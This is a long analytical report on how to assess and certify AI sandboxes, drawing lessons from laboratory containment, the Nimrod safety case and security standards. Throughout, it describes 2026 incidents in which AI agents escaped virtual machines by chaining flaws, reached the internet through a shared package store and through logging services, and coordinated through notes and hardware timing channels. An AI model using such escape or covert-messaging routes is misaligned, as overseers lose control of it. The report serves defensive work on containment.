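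The manual acknowledges that nobody has proved its point values mathematically. It also warns that a combination of flaws may deserve a lower rating than each flaw would alone, because one can make another easier to exploit. In practice, evaluators may give such combinations little attention. In slides on adapting the scores to connected devices, GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, says that multi-part attacks are "not really considered". It describes an attack that scales from one device to many as catastrophic.

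The smartcard method handles scale better because it scores finding an attack separately from repeating it. The European Union's certification scheme uses this method, and ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) updates the scheme's guidance on it. For an AI sandbox, the difficulty of repeating an attack should count for more than the difficulty of finding it, since thousands of later runs can reuse what one agent discovers.

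A Common Criteria certificate applies only to the version that the laboratory evaluated. After a minor change, the developer can analyze the change and argue that the assurance still holds, but a major change needs a new evaluation. This suits a smartcard that nobody can update, but GlobalPlatform points out that connected devices receive regular patches. Sandboxes do too, and a developer that waited for a new certificate before installing a patch would leave the flaw open in the meantime.

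### High-containment laboratories and the Pirbright drains

A laboratory that handles dangerous microbes is perhaps the closest physical comparison to a sandbox, because its safety depends on containing something that could spread if it escaped. Before the laboratory opens, engineers check that air flows inward, the filters catch fine particles and the waste treatment works. US federal guidance asks high-containment laboratories to repeat their tests every year and after any significant modification. More dangerous microbes fall under stricter containment categories. In 2007, Britain's environment department, Defra, licensed and inspected laboratories that worked with foot-and-mouth virus, under the strictest category for animal diseases.

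In August 2007, cattle on farms near Pirbright in Surrey caught foot-and-mouth disease. The Institute for Animal Health, which did research, and Merial, which made vaccines, had licensed facilities on a shared site nearby. Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, reported that inspectors had found no defects in the major safety features inside either facility's high-containment laboratories, including the air handling and filters.

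The virus most likely escaped through an old drainage system that both facilities used. Merial grew the virus in batches of 6,000 litres and disinfected its waste chemically before releasing it into the drains. A treatment plant run by the institute then disinfected it again. The pipes leading to the plant very probably leaked, so virus that survived the first treatment could get into the soil. Contractors' vehicles may have carried it to the first farm. Spratt stressed that nobody had proved this. The *Sixth Report* of the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills, from a parliamentary inquiry in 2008, notes that both official investigations thought the drains were the most probable source but could not establish which facility the virus came from.

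The inspectors had recognised that live virus might enter the laboratories' drains, so they counted the drains as part of the containment. But the pipes were not watertight, and they seem not to have had regular, thorough inspections. The institute, Merial and Defra had worried about them for several years without finding the money to replace them.

Merial's site director thought that the company's waste in the pipes probably contained live virus, but the institute's biological safety officer apparently did not know this. Each facility was partly relying on the other's precautions. According to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007), HSE found that Merial had met its duty to treat its waste, although live virus had probably entered the drains from its premises. The duty required a treatment step, but nobody had confirmed that the step worked well enough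 for the quantities involved.

OpenAI's package store resembles these drains because it was a shared service that carried material across the boundary, and its users trusted precautions further along. A developer should therefore record each boundary component's last test and the result, as well as its place on the diagram.

The people who should have asked for such tests had mixed incentives. Defra licensed and inspected the institute but also paid for about 65% of its work. Merial's site director, who had commercial interests to consider, was also its lead safety officer. Spratt recommended separating those two roles and suggested that an arm's-length body, such as HSE, should regulate such laboratories. AI developers face a similar problem when the company they pay to build a test also vouches for its isolation.

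### A safety case for an aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression and the crew could not reach. A safety case finished the year before had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

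*The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined how the people responsible had reached that conclusion. The case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage reproduced in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. But those who worked on it treated it as a box-ticking exercise because they assumed that the aircraft, which had flown for 30 years, was "safe anyway", according to a finding quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. They took a long record without a catastrophe as a reason not to look for places where a leak could meet a hot pipe, though the record was at best weak evidence about that hazard.

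*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, gives more detail. The original manufacturer wrote the safety case without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, few of whom knew it existed. About 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly resolved when officials accepted the case during a slide presentation. There had been fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, but people had grown used to them. OpenAI made a similar mistake in June 2026 when it let its evaluation continue.

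According to the Review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the safety case's independent adviser approved the work without reading the manufacturer's reports. Independent approval is little evidence of safety unless the adviser has the time, access and inclination to find problems.

### Does certification turn into paperwork?

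Critics of certification can cite Nimrod as proof that the process rewards paperwork more than safety. Haddon-Cave found that safety cases across the military were long, repetitive and obscure, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Consultants who had never seen the equipment wrote them to reach the answer the customer wanted, and auditors checked that the documents followed the right process. He traced similar complaints to an earlier inquiry into a fatal train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, where a former railway inspector said that auditors followed paper trails and did not check what was happening on the ground.

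The objection is stronger for AI than it was for aircraft. A long document used to be evidence that somebody had at least spent time on it, but a language model can produce hundreds of pages of plausible safety argument in an afternoon. A developer could also have a model draft the safety case for the sandbox meant to contain it. The model might miss the same weaknesses when writing the case as when helping to check the sandbox.

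Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly, but rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. In December 2009 the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to the statement *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), and agreed to create an independent military airworthiness authority.

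These reforms are sensible, but listing them is not evidence that risk cases prevent accidents. The events of 2026 offer some indirect support. At OpenAI and Anthropic, two pages stating what must stop an evaluation and who had checked that it was offline would have helped more than a long risk case that nobody on call had read.

Writing the safety case in-house is compatible with independent assessment because the two tasks are different. The engineers who run the cluster should write the case because they know, for example, that a shared password still works or that somebody left a test rule in place. Outsiders should try to find flaws in it, as Barrett and colleagues proposed for frontier AI in 2025. Neither happened with Nimrod, where outsiders wrote the case and nobody challenged it.

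A developer can also test its reviewers by applying the planted-flaw method to the case instead of the sandbox. It could add five false statements to a copy of the case, such as a claim that relies on a connection test of the wrong configuration version, and count how many the reviewers find. If they find only one, their approval of the real case is weak evidence that it is sound.

### What a sandbox developer can borrow

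Controlled configurations are the easiest requirement to apply to sandboxes, and may work better for them than for aircraft. A program can compare a sandbox's settings with the approved version at the start of each run and block the run if they differ, while an inspector can't compare every rivet in an aircraft with the approved drawing. The package store, the monitor and the settings of any outside evaluator need the same check. This check catches only departures from the version the developer approved, so someone still has to test that version.

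AI developers can also adopt graded rigour, as long as the grade depends on what could happen after a failure and not on how likely the developer thinks a failure is. Of the cluster's 50 configurations, most might run routine coding tasks with a model that has few hacking skills. Daily connection tests and a check of the settings may be enough for those. A handful might run hacking tests on a new model with its safeguards off. For these, the developer could also have the same model attack the boundary, stage escapes to test the monitor, and require an outside assessor's agreement before the first run. The assessor could then study a few configurations closely instead of skimming all 50. The package store would need the same grade as the strictest configuration that uses it, unless the hacking tests had a separate copy.

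OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find incidents of its own, which shows the value of incident reporting. Spratt attributed much of the good recent safety record of British laboratories to the investigation of past accidents. Staff at Pirbright logged minor exposures to the virus, apparently without being blamed. AI companies need the same tolerance, because engineers who expect blame for a misconfigured network rule are less likely to report it. Reports of near misses are particularly useful. For example, the agent's failed attack on OpenAI's package store on 8 May would have been worth reporting to other developers.

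Failure rates measured over long service do not transfer to AI sandboxes, because the record starts over with each new model. A developer can still measure how often its staff misconfigure a network or a disk fills up, but it has no past data on how often a new model will find a flaw in a hypervisor.

These industries also rely on designs changing slowly. An aircraft may keep the same basic design for decades, so a change impact analysis that takes weeks is acceptable. A sandbox may change several times a day. It still makes sense to repeat whatever checks a change affects, but for most changes a program has to select and run them. People can then concentrate on changes that alter the threat, such as a new model or a new shared service.

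A certificate also matters because someone can withhold it. A developer can use the grades of evidence that Singh and colleagues proposed in 2026 to see that its support for a claim is weak, but the grades can't stop a run. At Pirbright, people knew for years that the pipes were faulty while work with live virus continued. Spratt advised that, until the drains were sound, facilities should work with the virus only if they completely inactivated their waste before it entered the drains. A developer could adopt a similar rule for its cluster. No run that depends on the package store could start if a test of the store was overdue or had failed, and the team that wants the results could not grant an exception.

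## How far do these standards assume an attack surface that is fixed and can be listed?

A rule that stops runs when a test of the package store is overdue works only if the store is on the list of things to test. Safety standards depend on lists like this. Engineers list the hazards, the attackers or the parts of a product, then show that each item is under control. The method can tolerate a few omissions if the list changes slowly. With AI sandboxes, it is harder to keep the omissions few and the changes slow. Software that nobody has changed can also become easier to attack when a more capable model arrives.

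### Where the assumption enters

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, such as a run reaching the internet, and works down through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Engineers then estimate a probability for each branch, and any branch they left out counts as zero. Suppose the branches drawn for the invented cluster add up to one failure in 300 million runs, or one every five years. If a route through the package store that the engineers left out works in one run in a million, the cluster will have five failures a month, but the calculated rate will still be one every five years.

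A failure-mode table works in the other direction, with engineers listing the ways each component could fail and then tracing the effects. For a package store, they would probably write that it might go offline or deliver the wrong file. When OpenAI's agents began leaving notes in their package store in May 2026, neither had happened. The agents were using the store's ordinary functions with credentials they had been issued, so there was no failure to list.

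Threat models list attackers and their routes of attack, and a Common Criteria certificate covers a product within a stated boundary. Benchmarks such as SandboxEscapeBench list known weaknesses. SandboxEscapeBench also covers only one family of sandboxes. According to *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a security comparison of the software that isolates agents, no equivalent test of models' abilities existed in June for Firecracker or three other alternatives to ordinary containers.

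Engineers in these fields know their lists are imperfect. Common Criteria evaluators look for flaws themselves, and aviation developers repeat checks after a change. But both practices work best when attackers improve slowly and changes go through a supervised process.

### The seven-layer taxonomy

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project published in March 2026, shows both the value and the limits of a list. Its author created it to compare products labelled as sandboxes, and has scored 26 of them. The taxonomy lists seven layers of defence: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and records of what the agent did. It also lists seven threats, including data theft, escape and denial of service.

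The project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, grades the strength of each layer from 0 to 4. A control the agent can ignore scores 1, one that a separate program enforces scores 2, and one that the kernel enforces irreversibly scores 3. A score of 4, "structural", is for hardware-enforced boundaries and for cases where the thing to protect or attack does not exist inside the sandbox. For example, a sandbox with no network device scores 4 for its network layer.

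Fixed rules then turn the layer scores into a verdict on each threat. If a reviewer's own judgement differs, "the mechanical result wins". This makes the scores easy to compare, and it exposes a common bad arrangement in which a strong virtual machine has an open network and readable passwords. But three of the verdicts look wrong when set against events in 2026:

| Threat | Scores needed to count as "addressed" | A case that appears to qualify | What happened |
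|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | Host separation 3, resource limits 2 | An ordinary virtual machine | An agent escaped |
| Denial of service | Host separation 2, resource limits 2 | Firecracker | An agent froze the host |
| Reaching other systems | Host separation 2, network 2 | OpenAI's research sandbox, if its host separation scored at least 2 | Agents reached the internet through the package store |

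The first two cases come from the test that Schneier drew attention to in September. The guide gives a 4 to isolation enforced by the processor's virtualisation features, on the grounds that the host kernel's attack surface doesn't exist inside the virtual machine. But part of the host kernel runs the virtual machine, and an agent can attack that part from inside, so virtualisation reduces the attack surface without removing it. The score also depends on the type of mechanism, not on whether the host has the latest fixes, which the Firecracker host lacked.

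The network score for OpenAI comes from TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, in which the chief executive of the software company Coder tried to score the sandbox from public disclosures. OpenAI had not disclosed enough to score three of the seven layers, including host separation, and the other scores were estimates. The article identifies two gaps in the taxonomy: it has no layer for what happens after containment fails, and its layer for records doesn't cover how quickly an alert reaches a person. There is at least one more gap, because no threat on the list covers thousands of runs pooling what they learn, although the threat of persistence partly covers the notes that OpenAI's agents left behind.

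When products are combined, the guide takes the highest score at each layer, so adding a product can never lower the total, even though every product adds code that an agent might attack. The guide does recognise one dependency, that a control enforced inside the sandbox can't be stronger than the sandbox's separation from the host.

The taxonomy can still be useful for choosing a product, but it would be a mistake to read "addressed" as evidence that a capable model can't get out. The taxonomy's author invites corrections, and the guide warns that a score based on documents is not a security audit.

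Another list, in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), also has seven layers and is more formal. If Rᵢ is the domain in which attacks on layer i take place, the definition requires

Rᵢ ∩ Rⱼ = ∅ for all i ≠ j,

so no two layers overlap. That avoids counting an attack surface twice, but it does not establish that the seven layers together cover everything. An attacker can also combine a weakness in one layer with a weakness in another.

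### Three ways the list can fail

The security company Trail of Bits describes the virtual-machine test in full in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026). Its tester told GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of the kind of virtual machine they would normally use to contain an agent, and strengthened the machine after each escape.

In the first round the agent attacked a kernel flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier. It froze the host without completing the escape, though Trail of Bits counts this as the first of three escapes. Comparing the installed kernel with the published fixes would have exposed the problem. The tester then installed every update the Linux distribution offered, and the agent escaped through two flaws in a networking library. The library's developers had fixed both, but the fixes had not reached the distribution. For the last round the tester rebuilt the virtual-machine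 software from the newest source code. After about twelve hours the agent escaped again by combining three zero-days with one older flaw.

The networking library shows how a list of the attack surface can be incomplete. It had handled data from the virtual machine all along, but the tester had not known what it was. An inventory of every program that processes such data would have included the library but would not have revealed its flaws.

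A list that was complete when written can also go out of date as the system changes. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access had since become routine. An assessment from before that change would no longer describe the system. The system can also change within a single run. Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports that Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, faulted OpenAI for relying on an assessment made at the start of the test. A long task can acquire new capabilities as it proceeds, and Alabi wants a new decision about whether to continue each time it does.

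The remaining kind of failure occurs when an attacker becomes able to use something that used to be harmless, even if nothing was omitted and the system hasn't changed. In each of the last two rounds, one of the flaws had a public fix that carried no security label. Within hours, the agent searched through a great many routine fixes and found the one that mattered to this particular machine. Few human attackers would have had the patience to do this.

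Attack scores based on human effort hide this kind of failure. In the earlier Common Criteria example, a flaw in the cluster's package store scored 14 points, 13 of them for two months of an expert's work. If a model finds the same flaw in a day for a user with no special skill, the attack scores 1 point. Its rating drops from "moderate" to "basic", though nobody has altered the store. Evaluators could add points if only a few people have access to the model, but those points would no longer apply once a similar model went on sale.

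Developers can fix an incomplete list of an attack surface by searching harder, and keep it current by tracking changes to the system. Neither helps much against a more capable attacker, because signs of that new capability appear outside the system. A new model may make the developer's evidence obsolete even when the change log is empty.

### Estimating what is missing

The number of repeats in testers' reports gives some indication of how many weaknesses they have missed. If they keep reporting the same few, they have probably found most of what they are able to find, but if nearly every report is new, many more remain to be found.

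The Good-Turing method turns this into a number. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If testers have made N reports and n₁ weaknesses appear in only one report each, the chance that the next report is new is about

n₁ / N.

If 60 reports contain 40 distinct weaknesses, 30 of which were reported only once, the estimate is 30/60, so about half of the next reports should describe something new. This is because, for 30 of the 60 reports, none of the other 59 mentions the same weakness. Half of the reports are therefore new compared with the rest, and the next report should be about as likely to be new.

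Far more than half of the weaknesses could remain, each hard to find. Another statistician, Anne Chao, devised a rough minimum for the number still unseen, n₁² / (2n₂), where n₂ is the number of weaknesses reported exactly twice. If n₂ is 5, the minimum is 900/10, or 90. The 40 weaknesses on the developer's list would then be less than a third of the total.

Both estimates need reports from testers who work separately and carry nothing over from earlier tests. The developer has to keep duplicate reports, which bug trackers often merge, and leave flaws unfixed in the test copy so that later testers can find them too. The Trail of Bits results would not work for either estimate, because one agent kept one log and the tester repaired the machine between rounds.

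Even if the developer has done all this, the estimate doesn't hold for a more capable attacker. Suppose testing continues until there are 600 reports, and only six weaknesses have been reported once. The estimated chance that the next report describes a new weakness falls to 6/600, or 1%. That is a good forecast for the same testers. But it doesn't account for flaws that a more capable attacker might find and these testers never could, because those flaws had no chance of appearing in the reports.

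The developer can check whether this has happened only once a new model exists, by giving that model the same test copies. If 15 of its first 20 reports are new, the 1% is no longer valid.

### Listing what is permitted

A developer can list what an agent may do and block everything else, rather than try to list every attack. The developer then doesn't have to foresee attacks that depend on a blocked action. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats three such restrictions as mandatory: no connections to arbitrary sites, no changes to files outside the agent's workspace, and no changes to configuration files anywhere. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes similar defaults for the company's coding agent, which has no network access and can write only within its workspace. The agent can still read most other files on the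 computer because compilers and other tools need them.

Permit-lists are weak because each entry names something without describing everything it can do. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, discussed an attack on an agent made by the data company Snowflake. The agent's designers considered a command for displaying files safe, so they let the agent run it without human approval. The attackers hid a second command inside it. Willison considers lists of approved commands inherently unreliable and prefers a sandbox that limits what the whole process can do, whatever commands it runs.

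Lists of approved addresses can fail in the same way, as one of Anthropic's did. In October, Willison described another case, since repaired, in which ChatGPT's web pages accepted scripts from only a handful of sites, including YouTube. Researchers found a YouTube function that would return code of their choosing, so a script from an approved site could still contain an attacker's code.

A permitted action may also cause harm later, through another program. In an example from OpenAI, the sandbox allows an agent to alter a code-formatting tool stored in its workspace. When the user next saves a file, their editor may run the altered tool outside the sandbox. Examining permissions one at a time would not reveal this, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Thirty permitted functions make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

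Narrower entries help. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes being able to reach a resource from having authority to use it in a particular way, and wants each permission to specify who may take which action on which resource, under what condition. For the cluster, "a run may download these files from the store" is much better than "a run may contact the store", and would have ruled out the notes. But if the store itself enforces the narrower rule, a zero-day in the store defeats that rule along with everything else. A small separate program in front of the store would be a better place to enforce it.

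### Making the surface small enough to list

A permit-list is easier to check when there is little to permit. The Trail of Bits test offers direct evidence that removing features protects even against unknown flaws. The agent found four flaws that it did not use in its final escape. One needed a display, which the virtual machine did not have. With another, the host's access controls blocked the files the agent wanted.

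The same test also shows that a developer may have to do more than remove unnecessary features. Before the last escape, the tester had rebuilt the virtual-machine software with only the features it needed. The networking library and the host kernel remained, and the agent used them to escape. Only Firecracker, which has far fewer features, prevented an escape.

Developers choosing between such systems can use comparisons like *AI Code Sandboxes*, which covers attack surface, past flaws and the speed of repairs, among other properties. Its threat model is a hostile program with no outbound network access, so the results apply to the isolating software and not to a sandbox with a package store attached. A system with few known flaws may be well built, or earlier attackers may not have looked at it closely.

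Even on a very small attack surface, a developer can list only the points of contact, not the flaws behind them. If a sandbox permits only ten requests to a hypervisor, the developer can list all ten, but the code that handles any of them might still contain a zero-day. Ten requests are few enough, though, to attack thoroughly or cover with a proof. Some attack surface always remains because every sandbox has to run on a processor.

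### Starting from unacceptable outcomes

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that accidents often happen while every component works as specified, because nobody adequately controls the system as a whole. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), therefore starts with the losses people refuse to accept rather than a list of faulty parts.

For the cluster, one such loss is damage to an outside organisation. The hazard that leads to it is a run that can affect a system it has no permission to affect. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that no run may affect such a system by any route. The analysts then draw the control structure, which shows who or what can act on each part of the system and what information comes back. Finally, they ask how each control action could be unsafe and why that might happen.

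There are four ways for a control action to be unsafe, and the decisions to stop or restart an evaluation illustrate all of them:

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert |
| Somebody takes it when it is dangerous | OpenAI restarted the evaluation on 7 July without having the same model attack the rebuilt store |
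| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | On 19 July, responders began stopping runs more than five hours after the alert |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | A developer supervises a restarted evaluation for one day, and agents get out on the next |

The last example is invented. The others are things OpenAI's staff did or failed to do, and none of them would appear on a list of software flaws. STPA also covers the two gaps that Coder's chief executive found in the taxonomy, because it involves examining what happens after a failure and how quickly.

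A method is easy to fit to accidents that have already happened, so a fairer test is whether an analyst in April 2026 would have noticed the package store. A diagram of the control structure would probably have shown the runs connected to the store and the store connected to the internet, since the store's job was to fetch packages. The constraint should then have led somebody to ask what stopped a run from reaching the internet through the store. But the diagram is also a list, limited to the connections the analyst believes exist. An analyst who believed Anthropic's evaluation machines were offline would have left out their connection to the internet.

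STPA deals best with a more capable attacker, but only partly. A constraint against reaching outside systems applies to weak and strong models alike, so the developer doesn't have to rewrite it for each release. But the evidence that a particular control satisfies the constraint depends on the attacker. STPA also doesn't produce a probability, so the developer can't use it alone to support a claim of one failure in 60 million runs.

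### Testing with an attacker at least as capable

If a list of known attacks goes out of date when a better attacker arrives, the tester must at least match the model that the sandbox will hold in skill, time, tools and information. A single twelve-hour attack is a serious test of a virtual machine on a desktop computer, but the cluster gets through twelve hours of agent work about every six seconds if each run lasts an hour. Most of that work will not be an attack, but under the developer's threat model it could be.

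No stronger model is available to test the newest model's sandbox, so the newest model has to test it. This is circular, because the test requires a sandbox that can contain the model, and no one has yet shown that any sandbox can. The developer can avoid this problem by running the first tests on separate machines with no physical connection to any network.

A model used as the tester might also hold back, or miss an attack that a later run finds by chance. The developer can compensate by giving the tester advantages that an ordinary run lacks, such as the source code, a list of recent fixes and control of one layer from the start. If the tester still fails, the result also applies to somewhat stronger attackers, although nobody knows how much stronger.

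CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* reports that none of the security company's offensive agents has escaped its sandboxes, which have seven layers of control, and that the company keeps testing the sandboxes against new capabilities. The repeated testing is the valuable part, because the absence of escapes shows only that the sandboxes held against the strongest agent that tried, in the time it had.

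### Would a well-built sandbox be enough?

Several security engineers think the 2026 incidents had more to do with poorly built sandboxes than with AI. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quoted the day after OpenAI's disclosure, believed that a freely available 2025 model with suitable tools could have managed this kind of escape and attack on most networks. "This is only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes," he wrote. Coder's chief executive called the escape a red herring and expected that a properly configured sandbox would have led to a very different outcome. Alderson, an engineer who had warned about agent sandboxes in January, had expected ordinary users' bad configurations to cause trouble and was surprised to see the problem at leading AI companies.

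A good deal of evidence supports them. Green (2026) reports in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that when OpenAI rebuilt the package store in July, it left a weeks-old kernel flaw unpatched. Even the virtual machine in the Trail of Bits test ran on an older Linux distribution with slow updates, and the tester had switched off the kernel's protections against processor flaws, although the final escape did not depend on that.

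Calling a sandbox "well built" or "secure" means little if people use those terms only for sandboxes that have not yet failed. Until the summer of 2026, a virtual machine with current updates was the generally accepted way to contain an agent. The claim is useful only if it specifies a design in advance and that design then withstands an attack by the model it is meant to contain. Firecracker has passed one such test so far.

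A stronger argument for optimism is that any given version of a program has a finite number of flaws, and developers can use the same models as attackers to find and repair them. If they do this before each release, the supply of usable flaws may eventually run out. Good-Turing estimates offer a way to check this. If the supply is running out, the share of new weaknesses in testers' reports should fall, and should stay low when the next model joins the testing. If the share jumps with every new model, the flaws are not running out, and developers are only learning what the previous model could find. Updates also introduce new flaws, so developers have to repair flaws faster than updates add them.

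Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who set out to referee the dispute, raises a problem that better-built sandboxes may not solve. OpenAI's agents changed one another's behaviour through instructions left in the package store, even though they ran in separate sandboxes. Green points out that email, shared documents and workplace chat could carry such instructions between personal agents. Researchers at OpenAI have shown that models will pass on instructions that copy themselves in this way, although Green knew of no case outside the laboratory. Self-copying instructions and channels to carry them could together make a worm, a program that spreads from one machine to the next.

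The worm could spread even if every agent's sandbox worked perfectly, because reading and sending messages is part of each agent's job. The developer of the invented cluster can avoid the problem by removing every channel between runs, but an assistant that answers email needs its channel, so its developer has to limit what it may do after reading a message from a stranger, including whom it may write to next.

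## What do developers and governments require now, and how is evidence kept valid?

After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published new rules for their sandboxes, three US agencies issued joint guidance, and California took OpenAI to court over how it had tested its models. Most of these rules list controls that a developer should have, but few specify how the developer should show that a control works or when it must do so again.

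### Anthropic's rules for evaluators and training

In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which the company says it also follows. The practices apply to hacking evaluations, not to customers who use Claude with its safeguards on. An auditor could check most of them from records. The right-hand column lists suggested records, which are not part of Anthropic's rules.

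| Practice | Record an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|
| A hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, connected only to the model's API (the interface that takes requests to the model), with the API keys kept outside | A dated log of connection attempts from each configuration |
| A check of the configuration before every evaluation | The times of the check and of the first run |
| Before the evaluation, the model studies the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, under close supervision | Transcripts, the time and tokens spent, and the supervisor's name |
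| Every task is solvable in principle | A working solution, run on the same version of the task |
| Every prompt states the targets, permitted actions and network limits | The prompt as sent |
| A live monitor knows these limits, alerts a person and ends a run that breaks them | Alert and stop times from staged violations |

The API connection needs its own test because it is the only permitted way out, and a user's documents have already left one sandbox through an approved Anthropic address.

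Anthropic also wants prompts to phrase limits as instructions, telling the model not to access the internet rather than stating that there is no internet access. An instruction still applies when the network settings are wrong. The prompts in Anthropic's own incidents falsely stated that there was no internet access, and Anthropic thinks this may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it saw were real.

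The rule that tasks must be solvable removes one reason for agents to probe the sandbox boundary. Evaluators can comply without dropping their hardest tasks, because a task can be solvable even if no model has solved it yet.

When an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted scope. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "reliably", so even an evaluator whose monitor misses one violation in five might pass.

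Anthropic had already put its training environments, meaning training tasks with their scoring rules and settings, through a re-approval process. In April the company froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for problems such as misconfiguration, broken tasks and scoring rules that a model could cheat. Owners had to fix each flagged environment, and reviewers had to certify it again before it could return to training. At the same rate, at least five of the invented cluster's 50 configurations would be out of use.

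The weak point was human review of the flags. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. Auditors should therefore ask for the dismissed flags as well as the upheld ones, and re-examine a sample.

### OpenAI's offline training

Beyond using the virtual machines and two network layers already described, OpenAI planned in August to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries, have its models regularly attack the research environments, and be able to halt every evaluation of a given type at once. Some of these tools were still in development, and an auditor in August could have checked only whether work on those was on schedule.

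The new boundary soon failed. On 20 September, a model in training reached the web through a misconfigured DNS server (a machine that looks up internet addresses). TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI then suspended its main training for almost two weeks. Detection worked much better than in July. According to Business Today, the monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Testing connections, including address lookups, after the last network change would have exposed the fault before a model used it.

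When OpenAI resumed training in October, it gave its most advanced models a stored copy of the web and no live internet access. It kept connections to a few outside services for metrics, logging and authentication, then had its own agents attack the environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services and used them to get limited internet access. A connection used only to send logs can therefore weaken the environment's isolation, even though the logs are meant to help protect it.

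In the same tests, agents escaped from microVMs, a class of small, specialised virtual machines that includes Firecracker, by combining several bugs. Other agents passed messages between isolated machines by manipulating hardware timing. Timing channels, which seL4's proofs leave out, are therefore now a practical concern for keeping runs separate. OpenAI contributed security patches to the Linux kernel and other open-source projects, and added systems to detect covert communication.

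This was a far more serious test than any OpenAI had reported before July. The attackers used hundreds of billions of tokens, enough for thousands of attempts at SandboxEscapeBench's largest budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. But the campaign tested the environment before the repairs, and the attackers succeeded. Evidence for the repaired version has to come from another campaign of similar size, preferably one that reports how many of its findings were new. OpenAI states that its monitoring currently catches all attempts to get around its security, but it can only know this about attempts that somebody eventually noticed.

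By November the company had made such attacks continuous. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to reach the internet, escape, or communicate with agents they should be isolated from. It also introduces safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before release. OpenAI relies most on sandboxing and monitoring in the research stage, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. However, its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions, so an auditor would have to treat that review as optional.

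### Voluntary commitments in Washington and London

Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers. A company should have internal controls, a team that checks whether they work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives all their reports. The controls should ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.

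The accord creates no new regulation. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that, according to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. The commitment to an outside auditor could be valuable, but the two-page text does not specify what the auditor must see or test.

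On 16 October, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It contains ten voluntary practices for training and testing "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI in general. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests.

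The agencies tell developers to expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. They recommend using new infrastructure for each run, keeping a strict list of permitted addresses behind a monitored gateway, and having both people and models attack the controls before they go into use. They advise using models as attackers only where a model that strays from its task could not harm critical systems.

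The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The failed attack on OpenAI's package store on 8 May would count as a near miss, so developers have a reason to record such events before an escape occurs.

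National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that whether an event counts as a control incident depends on whether the agent's action was "uninstructed". If an agent obeys instructions that an attacker hid in a file, the agencies do not treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident. That distinction may help lawyers decide who is responsible, but the boundary has failed whether or not the agent was instructed, so a developer estimating how often it fails should count both kinds of failure. It is also unclear how to classify an agent that follows a note left by another agent, as many of OpenAI's agents did.

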